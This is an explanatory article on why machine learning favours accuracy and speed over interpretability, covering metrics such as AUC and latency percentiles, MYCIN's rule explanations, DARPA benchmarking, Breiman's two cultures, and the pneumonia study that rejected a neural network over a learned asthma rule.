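# Why AI development puts accuracy and speed before interpretability, and when safety-critical fields demand transparency

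## What accuracy, speed and interpretability mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a scan into a probability of cancer, an email into the label "spam", or a camera image into a list of objects on the road. The result is called a model. Developers can usually build many models for the same job, and most choose among them by how often a model is right, how fast it answers and what it costs to run. They consider whether a person can follow the model's reasoning only afterwards, if at all. This habit can be called performance-first development.

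Hospitals, vehicle regulators and robot makers deal with machines that can injure people, and they often say they also want transparency. The word can mean a model that people can read, or records, tests and documents that people can check. A system can meet one of these demands and fail the other. This section defines the terms needed to tell them apart, starting with the measures developers already use.

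### Scores that need only a test set or a clock

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct on a test set, a batch of examples with known answers that the developers kept out of training. Google's online machine learning course gives the example of a model that classifies 100 tumours as malignant or benign. The model correctly labels 90 of the 91 benign tumours but misses eight of the nine malignant ones. Its accuracy is 91%, the same as that of a model that labels every tumour benign.

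Developers know that accuracy can mislead in this way, and they have other measures to use alongside it. Recall is the share of real cancers that the model catches, which is one in nine in this example. Precision is the share of its cancer calls that are right, which is one in two. Google advises choosing among such measures by asking which kind of mistake is worse.

Many classifiers produce a score, such as a probability of cancer, and somebody then picks the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures performance without depending on that choice. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification* describes the area under it as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three malignant tumours get scores of 0.9,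 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model ranks eleven of the twelve malignant-benign pairs correctly (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model that calls everything benign also gets 0.5, because it gives every tumour the same score and ties count half.

Latency is the time between a request and the system's answer. A busy service handles thousands of requests, so engineers report a percentile, the time within which a given share of requests finish. If nine requests take 40 milliseconds each and the tenth takes 400, the average is 76 milliseconds but the 90th percentile is 40, so a report that gives only the 90th percentile doesn't show the slow request.

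For many purposes, leaving out the slowest requests is fine. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) used the 90th percentile for single streams of requests, and gave servers between 15 and 250 milliseconds to answer, depending on the task. (A benchmark is a shared dataset, task and score used to rank competing systems.) Slow requests matter more in a car. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) set the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks such as detecting objects, but kept the 90th for the language model in the infotainment system, because nobody's safety depends on it. At 15 camera frames a second, the 90th percentile leaves out the slowest one or two frames each second, while the 99.9th leaves out about one a minute. Rarer delays take longer to measure, but a company can still finish a test run at the stricter percentile in about a day.

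A chatbot sends its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, so it has two latencies. If the first token arrives half a second after the request and the next hundred take three more seconds, the time to first token is 0.5 seconds and the time per further token is 30 milliseconds. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) computes both by subtracting timestamps, without adding measuring code to the software under test. Industry benchmarks now set limits on both. According to the software company Red Hat, the limits for one reasoning model in version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference are under 3 seconds to the first token and under 80 milliseconds for each one after it, both at the 99th percentile.

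Measuring accuracy and speed takes very little human work. In the automotive benchmark, a program sends the requests, and scripts calculate latency and accuracy from the logs. Someone had to label the test set once, but ranking each further model takes only computing time and doesn't require anyone to know how the model works.

### Reading a model, or reading about it

Interpretability has no such procedure, partly because the word covers several properties. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton separated them in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorted its models by Lipton's scheme, while calling interpretability "an ill-defined concept". The main division is between understanding how a model works and getting some other account of what it did.

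A model can be understood at three levels. The most demanding is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. For example, a hospital alarm might warn nurses that a patient is about to deteriorate. It gives two points for a breathing rate above 24, two for a systolic blood pressure below 100 and one for an age over 75, and it rings at three points. Any nurse can see that an 80-year-old breathing 26 times a minute will set it off. What counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but human patience is limited, so Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A rule list with thousands of entries fails the test, and a small enough neural network might do better.

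Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must make sense by itself, even if the whole model is too long for anyone to work through. An alarm that adds up separate contributions from sixty readings could qualify if the readings are meaningful, because a doctor can inspect each contribution. But a part can look clearer than it is. In Lipton's example of a linear model that relates flu risk to vaccination, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

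The last level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers. Such a proof reassures people who retrain the model, but it does not explain to a nurse why the model set off an alarm.

An interpretable model is one whose own structure lets a person follow how inputs lead to an output, as in a short rule list or an additive model. A black box model is one whose computation people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a hospital ward alarm that runs on three lines of rules is a black box to a patient if the manufacturer will not publish them.

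A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a model's output after the fact, while the model itself remains a black box. The explanation may be a sentence of text, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most change the output if they changed. Developers can therefore keep whichever model scores best, which is useful if readable models are less accurate (researchers dispute whether they are). However, the explanation may be wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game while another learned to produce the explanations that human players had given. Its explanations could sound plausible without describing what the first model did. Saliency maps are also unstable, since moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Lipton adds that human brains are black boxes too, and that the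 process by which a doctor reaches a decision may differ from the one by which the doctor explains it.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to recover the computation inside a trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

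### Why interpretability has no agreed score

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three ways to test whether people understand a model. The first has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. The second gives ordinary volunteers a simpler exercise, such as predicting the model's output. The third involves no people and measures a proxy for understanding, such as the number of rules in the model. Each method costs less than the one before it but gives weaker evidence about whether the explanation helps anyone. The proxies are also hard to compare with one another. A model that uses few inputs and a model that uses few typical cases are both simple, but there is no common unit for measuring which is simpler.

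Testing interpretability with people is also difficult. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring even simulatability, which seems the easiest property to measure. One earlier study had measured how far people's estimates fell from the model's output, while the 2020 paper counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Understanding may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports a taxonomy that separates satisfaction with an explanation, comprehension of it, and the joint performance of the person and the system. It also cites an argument that satisfaction and comprehension predict performance poorly, so people can like an explanation and learn about the model from it without making better decisions.

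*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys of automatic measures for explanations, one of which had identified close to a hundred metrics, with the same name sometimes attached to different calculations. A popular metric, deletion AUC, blanks out the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and tracks the fall in the model's confidence. A big fall should mean that the explanation found what the model was using, but it may also mean that the altered image is too unlike the images the model was trained on. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), three such metrics ranked the same two models differently. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) put the scarcity of standard measures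 first among the field's challenges, since it leaves users with no good way to tell which of two close variants of an explanation method is more useful.

Better metrics would solve some of this, but Lipton identified a deeper obstacle. The usual scores need only predictions and correct answers, so when people also ask for an interpretation, they probably care about something those scores leave out. If anyone could write it as a formula, developers would add it to the score and the problem would be solved. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the missing part incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can put an error bar on uncertainty, such as noise in a sensor reading, but not on a kind of failure that nobody thought to list.

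Interpretability might still be measurable for one fixed purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that researchers have formally defined fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work followed. A single score for every purpose seems much less likely, because a doctor with a minute to decide and a scientist with a week to study a model need different things from an explanation. Meanwhile, developers who need to compare many models quickly can already use accuracy, AUC and latency.

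### Four things people call transparency

Lipton used "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works. In regulation and procurement, the word more often means disclosing how a system was built, tested and used, whether or not anyone understands its inner computation. The second meaning is more useful, and it leaves "interpretable" to describe the model itself. In everyday use, "transparent" can refer to a readable model, an explanation of one output, disclosure about development, or records of operation. A system can have any one of these without the others.

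Suppose a bedside alarm follows a three-line rule, printed on a card beside every bed. The model is readable, but the alarm shows no reason when it rings. The manufacturer won't disclose which patients the thresholds came from, and the device stores nothing. A nurse at the bedside can work out why the alarm rang by checking the patient's readings against the card, but nobody can do so the next morning because the readings are gone.

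If a neural network that takes in two hundred measurements replaces the rule, and a second program displays "breathing rate, age" beside each alarm, staff get an explanation of every output. But they cannot check the explanation against the network, they know nothing about the training data, and there is still no log.

In another version, the alarm uses the same network without the display, but the manufacturer publishes a thorough document. According to the document, the manufacturer trained the model on 80,000 admissions at two hospitals, tested it at a third, measured an AUC of 0.88 and included no children. Such documents already have standard forms, including model cards for models and datasheets for datasets, on which Gipiškis and Kurasova based their own proposal. A children's hospital would learn from the document not to buy the alarm, but a family asking about last Tuesday night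 would find no answer in it.

The last version has only a log, which records every reading, score, software version and alarm. After a patient dies, an investigator finds that the patient's breathing rate was 30 for three hours and the alarm did not sound. The investigator cannot learn why from the log, but can use it to find out how many other patients had similar readings without an alarm, and whether the problem began with a software update.

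An auditable design lets an outsider check a system's behaviour through records, inspectable parts, test evidence or documents. The alarm with the log is partly auditable even though nobody can read its model, and the alarm with the printed rule is less auditable than it seems. A black box can also have inspectable parts. UniAD, one of the networks in the automotive benchmark, handles perception, prediction and planning within a single model, and Shojaei and colleagues note that its modular build allows safety checks on each stage.

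### When a failure can injure someone

A use of AI is safety-critical if a failure in it can injure or kill. Using an object detector to decide whether a car brakes is safety-critical, but using the same detector to sort holiday photographs is not. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* contrasts a film recommender, whose mistakes have no serious consequences, with a car that has to detect cyclists. An explanation might show that the car's detector relies mainly on a bicycle's two wheels, which would prompt an engineer to ask about bicycles whose side bags partly cover the wheels.

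Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that explanation is unnecessary when bad results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system so well in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Long testing can therefore replace interpretability even in some safety-critical systems, and one of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance. But they also argue that a complex system is almost never completely testable, since nobody can list every scenario in which it might fail. Whether a safety-critical system needs an interpretable model therefore depends largely on how much of the risk testing and records can cover in its field, and on what has to cover the rest. Some industries use a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

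Three questions help to classify a use of AI: how much harm does an error do, who is harmed, and would anyone notice? A bad film recommendation wastes the viewer's evening, and the viewer notices within minutes. The ward alarm can make two kinds of error. A false alarm sends a nurse on a short walk, and the nurse knows at once that it was false. A missed deterioration can kill a patient, and it is hard to notice at the time because the alarm stays silent, just as it does for a healthy patient.

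A model can score well on tests and still have a fault that its developers don't notice. Lipton imagines an image classifier that learns from pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may label everything orange a basketball and still score well on test pictures from the same collection. The fault would show up only when someone gave it a picture of another orange object, such as the fruit.

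## From programs that explained themselves to programs ranked by score, 1970s to 2001

MYCIN, one of the best-known AI programs of the 1970s, could give reasons for its advice. Researchers at Stanford University built it to help doctors treat serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. It was an expert system, meaning that it relied on if-then rules, which programmers wrote with the help of specialists, and did not learn from examples.

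### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Under a typical rule, if an organism looks round under a microscope and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), this is evidence of strength 0.8, where 1 would be certainty, that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes one cause of meningitis. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the programmers built every rule from a library of 60 components, each with its own English template. The program could therefore print any rule in English without anyone writing explanations by hand.

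MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify it and checked whether their conditions were met, either by using further rules or by asking the doctor. It kept a record of each goal, each rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

The program drew its explanations from this record. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor is prompted for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and types WHY, which displays the rule in use. Three of its conditions already hold, since the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule gives evidence of 0.8 for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and displays the rule that depends on the family. The doctor can also type HOW to see where an established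 fact came from. The program cites Rule 27 for the oxygen requirement and the doctor's own answer to question 11 for the gram stain.

The explanations MYCIN displayed were translations of the rules it was running, so they were not post hoc. People could read its model and check the record it kept.

But reading a rule was not always enough to understand it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls joining the project in 1975 and soon writing an essay on why a simple rule relating the antibiotic tetracycline to the patient's age was hard to understand. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can permanently stain growing teeth, but a reader who sees only the drug and the age limit can't work that out. Clancey's paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules condense deeper knowledge of disease,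 and that only this knowledge can justify them.

The project's own retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, describes a related weakness. MYCIN stored definitions, causal facts and mere correlations in the same format. It made no distinction between "All *E. coli* are gram-negative rods", which is true by definition, and a link between left-handedness and *E. coli* infection at one hospital, which would be chance. A doctor could see what a rule would do but could not tell whether it was sound.

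### Good advice that never reached the wards

The MYCIN team tested the program's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first two studies, in which infectious disease experts reviewed 15 cases and approved of about 75% of the advice. The team could not tell whether this was good, because nobody had measured how often experts approve of one another's advice. The experts also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague.

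The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. The prescriptions came from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved.

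| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

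The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and the study covered only ten cases, so it shows that the program was about as good as the specialists rather than better. The study also did not test MYCIN's explanations, because the raters saw only prescriptions in a standard format. A black box that prescribed the same drugs would also have scored 65%.

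MYCIN never entered routine use. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, most doctors were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult the program, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The team also lost two of its infection experts and struggled to find money to extend the rules. It stopped active work on MYCIN in 1978, and new antibiotics soon made the program's knowledge outdated.

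In 1980 the team surveyed doctors about what they wanted from such programs, and the doctors ranked the ability to explain advice first. Many of them were attending a course on AI in medicine, so they may have been unusually interested in how programs reason, although the survey also included other local doctors. MYCIN could already explain its advice, but its developers held it back, mainly because it was slow and awkward to use. They never ran the planned trial on the wards, so nobody found out how much the explanations would have helped.

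They designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to take up little of the doctor's time. It advised on chemotherapy, replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and took five to seven minutes to use. A Stanford cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981.

### One task, one hidden test set, one score

Meanwhile, investors were funding companies that promised expert systems for hard problems such as medical diagnosis. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how these programs disappointed them. Specialists had to write in every relationship by hand, and a program could fail absurdly if they forgot one. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had programmed it to consider the patient's sex. Readable rules did not prevent such failures, since checking a written rule is much easier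 than noticing a missing one. By the late 1980s, AI start-ups were closing and grants were becoming scarce.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had for decades given leading AI groups two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to tell good research from bad. A history that DARPA commissioned describes them watching for nervousness and sweating when researchers gave presentations.

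Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one attempt in the early 1970s, the field then received almost no funding until 1986.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show at once what the agency was getting for its money. Researchers came to call this the common task method, or benchmarking. It works as follows:

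1. The funder chooses a useful problem and reduces it to a task that researchers can attempt and measure, such as transcribing recorded speech.
2. The organisers set aside test recordings that no competitor has seen, along with the correct transcripts.
3. Each team builds a system in whatever way it likes.
4. The organisers run every system on the test recordings and count the words it gets right.
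5. The team with the highest score wins the grant, but all teams must share their methods, so that everyone can build on the best one.

The test recordings have to stay hidden, because a team that had them could tune its system to those sentences and score well without being able to transcribe anything else.

The score can still hide differences that matter to a user. Suppose a speaker says "the patient does not have a fever". One system transcribes "a fever" as "the fever", and another drops "not". Each gets six of the seven words right, or 86%, but the second has reversed the meaning. Koch and Peterson note that people knew at the time that the measure was crude and ignored such things as meaning, idiom and a word's importance in its sentence.

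The score also doesn't measure whether anyone can follow the system's workings, how much data and computing it needs, how well it would work for speakers unlike those in the test, or what consequences its mistakes would have. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team's list of things to evaluate went well beyond correct answers and included the soundness of a program's reasoning, the quality of its explanations, its hardware, its efficiency and its cost. But evaluation by people is much slower than automatic scoring. In MYCIN's second study, some experts took more than a year to return their forms, even though the team had paid them a small fee.

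Charles Wayne, another DARPA programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical system from the company BBN. The BBN system used a hidden Markov model, a method that uses recorded examples to estimate which words most probably produced a sequence of sounds. It won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively.

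### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking changed what AI researchers counted as progress. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the contests and engineers who built some of the competing methods, and studied archives and old professional magazines. To estimate how fast researchers were publishing on five approaches to AI, they also searched for related keywords in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

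According to Koch and Peterson, scientists in most fields weigh several qualities of a new idea, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power, and reach agreement slowly through peer review and citation. They call this organic evaluation. They call benchmarking formal evaluation. It quickly measures one quality, which in AI was predictive accuracy. Over time, the main machine learning conferences came close to requiring a record score for publication. The safest plan for a researcher was then to make a small improvement to the current best system. A researcher whose system was easier to understand but scored slightly lower had a much weaker case for publication.

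The shift to ranking programs by score took a long time. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers favoured decision trees and other models that people could inspect. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data, and theorists studied the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its simplicity. The main families of models were reasonably close in accuracy, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds. Work on neural networks took off only in 2013, after one won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin.

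A scoring system that had been in place for 25 years can't fully explain that change. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper by the same two researchers, describes a feedback loop. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled. Because those networks were opaque, reviewers found it harder to judge them in other ways and relied more on benchmarks. This seems a better explanation than the contests alone. The paper counts show clearly which methods spread, but the evidence for why they spread is weaker because it depends largely on archives and people's memories of events decades earlier.

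Benchmarks also solved real problems. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system. Two contests settled the matter after years of argument had failed to. The contests also opened the field to outsiders. The expert systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum recalled that, under the old system, a researcher who had studied under one of a few famous professors was "in". DARPA's contests gave industrial laboratories and universities the same test.

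Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research goals and encourage people to game the test. He defends them anyway, because the field has made real progress mainly by competing on them. He dates benchmarks to the late 1950s, well before DARPA's contests, and describes a lull in the 1970s and a revival in the late 1980s. DARPA may therefore have done more to spread the idea than to develop it, by tying money to scores.

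The strongest evidence in Hardt's defence is that an image classifier that beats another on a benchmark usually beats it on other sets of images too, even very different ones. The accuracy figures, unlike the rankings, do not carry over, even between similar datasets. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a benchmark about which of two designs is better, but a hospital learns much less about how often the better one will be wrong on its own patients.

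### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had a longer tradition of interpreting their models, which Leo Breiman attacked in 2001. He had spent 13 years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting smog in Los Angeles before joining the University of California, Berkeley. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, whom he put at 98% of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights, check that the formula fits, and then treat the weights as facts about the world. Algorithmic modellers don't claim to know how nature works, and look for any procedure that predicts well on data they have held back.

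Breiman's complaint about data models was that a statistician learns from them about the formula, which may have little to do with nature. Different formulas can also fit the same data almost equally well. With 30 possible inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error while disagreeing about which inputs matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same crime. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later drew the opposite lesson from it, that among so many good models there is often a simple one.)

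He also claimed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and Breiman gave it an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. A random forest, his preferred method, grows many trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The gain in accuracy varied. On a letter-recognition dataset, the error fell from 12.4% with a single tree to 3.4% with a forest, but on a set of diabetes records it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

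His main medical example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each. Since 32 of them died, a model that predicts survival for everyone is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. Both models' error rates are averages over 100 runs, each of which trained the model on a random 90% of the patients and tested it on the rest. Across 155 patients, those rates amount to about 27 mistakes for logistic regression and about 19 for the random forest.

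Breiman then looked at which measurements mattered. Judging by the regression's weights, these were numbers 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. To find out which measurements the forest relied on, he took the patients each tree had not trained on, shuffled one measurement's values among them, and recorded how much the error rose. This identified numbers 12 and 17, which were closely related, and a forest that used only one of them had an error of 14.3%. The shuffling is a kind of post hoc explanation, and here it was more informative than the readable model's weights. Breiman concluded that the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information".

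Another of Breiman's results weakens the claim that simpler models are less accurate. Logistic regression with number 12 as its only input had an error of 15.7%, which was lower than with all 19 measurements and closed a third of the gap to the forest. The full regression therefore did poorly partly because it used too many measurements for so few patients. The single-input model was also about as easy to interpret as a model can be. But Breiman needed the forest to find number 12, and because he found it using the same patients, the true error may be slightly higher than 15.7%.

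Several statisticians replied in the same issue. David Cox accepted that a black box could be the better choice for short-term predictions under stable conditions, such as flood forecasts. But people often want to predict what will happen when conditions change, for example how many cancers a 10% cut in medical X-rays would prevent. Cox thought such predictions were less reliable without some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers find them more exciting and put more effort into tuning them.

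Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, replied to Breiman that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. The company's clients insisted on models they could interpret, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a model before the company could use it. Its standard product was a scorecard, which assigns points for facts such as how often a customer has paid late and adds up the points. Hoadley built one from 27 such facts, and it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had developed on the same data. He gave no error rates and did not claim the result would hold for every dataset. He also tested the scorecard on samples from one, two and three years later, a kind of data he called rare, and it beat a shorter, more traditional scorecard on all of them.

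## The pneumonia study that turned down its most accurate model, 1990s to 2015

Hoadley's company lost no accuracy by using a readable scorecard. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a medical project in Pittsburgh chose a readable model even though they believed it would be somewhat less accurate.

The project's doctors and computer scientists, mostly from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. The disease led to over 900,000 American hospital admissions in 1987, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Treatment at home costs far less, and patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable there. The researchers planned to use findings available on arrival to predict each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit the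 high-risk patients and send the others home.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the ideal model as one that used a few key findings and that a doctor could work out on paper. Accuracy alone was a poor guide, as in Google's tumour example. The most accurate set of rules classified 89.9% of test patients correctly, but 9.8% of the patients it classified as low risk died. The doctors wanted that figure to be about 1%. A set of rules that achieved this classified 35% of patients as low risk, but only 44.6% of its classifications were correct because it put so many survivors in the high-risk group.

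### How far ahead was the neural network?

The larger of the project's two datasets covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Doctors chose 46 features to describe each patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Cooper and colleagues compared the eight models by counting how many patients died among those each model predicted would survive. Over the range they tested, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. They estimated that a later study would need at least 27,000 patients, and for some comparisons over two million, to show that any of the other models really differed from logistic regression. The neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression.

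The gap was much wider on the smaller dataset, where the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data from 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. The logistic regression result was odd, because the model had reached 0.83 when trained on only 800 patients but fell to 0.77 when trained on the full training set of 1,601. The researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables caused the drop. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly different from the network's score. Choosing a readable model therefore meant giving up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

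Even so, the 2005 paper argued for the most accurate model available. Doctors had admitted 406 of its 686 test patients, and the network would have admitted 292. If emergency departments across the US cut admissions at the same rate, they would save about $1.5 billion a year. This estimate assumed, as the paper acknowledged, that low-risk patients treated in hospital would have done just as well at home.

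### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana worked on the neural network as a graduate student. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that one night the rule-learning program produced a surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The researchers asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals would have admitted them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was accurate for patients who had received that care, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to admit might send people with asthma home untreated. An insurer,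 though, would be right to use the same pattern to forecast the cost of future claims.

The network had trained on the same data and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways the team could have repaired it: retraining it without the asthma patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabelling those patients as deaths. The team rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. For instance, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team knew about the asthma problem only because somebody had run a readable method on the same patients' data.

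Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that the team could change to zero or a positive number. The team decided to use only models they could understand, and chose logistic regression. This explanation comes mainly from Caruana, about two decades after the decision. But the 1997 paper had already noted that it is difficult to inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it.

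Michael Fine, a physician on the project, and other colleagues later used the same 14,199 patients to develop a score that doctors could calculate on paper by adding points for age, other diseases and abnormal findings. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, checked it on more than 40,000 other patients. The MSD Manual's *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* still prints the score and recommends outpatient treatment for up to 90 points and admission above that.

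### Additive models with pairwise terms

By 2015 Caruana was at Microsoft Research and returned to the pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also has terms for some pairs of features. If p is the probability of death, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

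The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is the same baseline for every patient, xⱼ is the patient's value for one feature, and fⱼ is the curve that turns it into a risk score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two features together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

The training software fits the single-feature curves first. It then searches for pairs of features that account for the remaining errors, and uses held-out data to decide how many pairs to keep. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

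A doctor reads each single-feature term from a graph that plots the risk score against the feature's value. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline score of roughly −2.2. If every other term is zero, a 40-year-old has a total of −2.47, or a 7.8% risk of death, and an 86-year-old has −1.85, or 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the 86-year-old's risk to at least about 30%.

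A pairwise term appears as a heat map, with colour showing the score for each combination of values. The heat map for age and cancer shows a pattern that two separate curves could not show. The added risk is highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer, but it rises with age among patients without it.

Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a bigger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained those models on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features each, and tested them on another 100,823. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. LogitBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees, but it builds them in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

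| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

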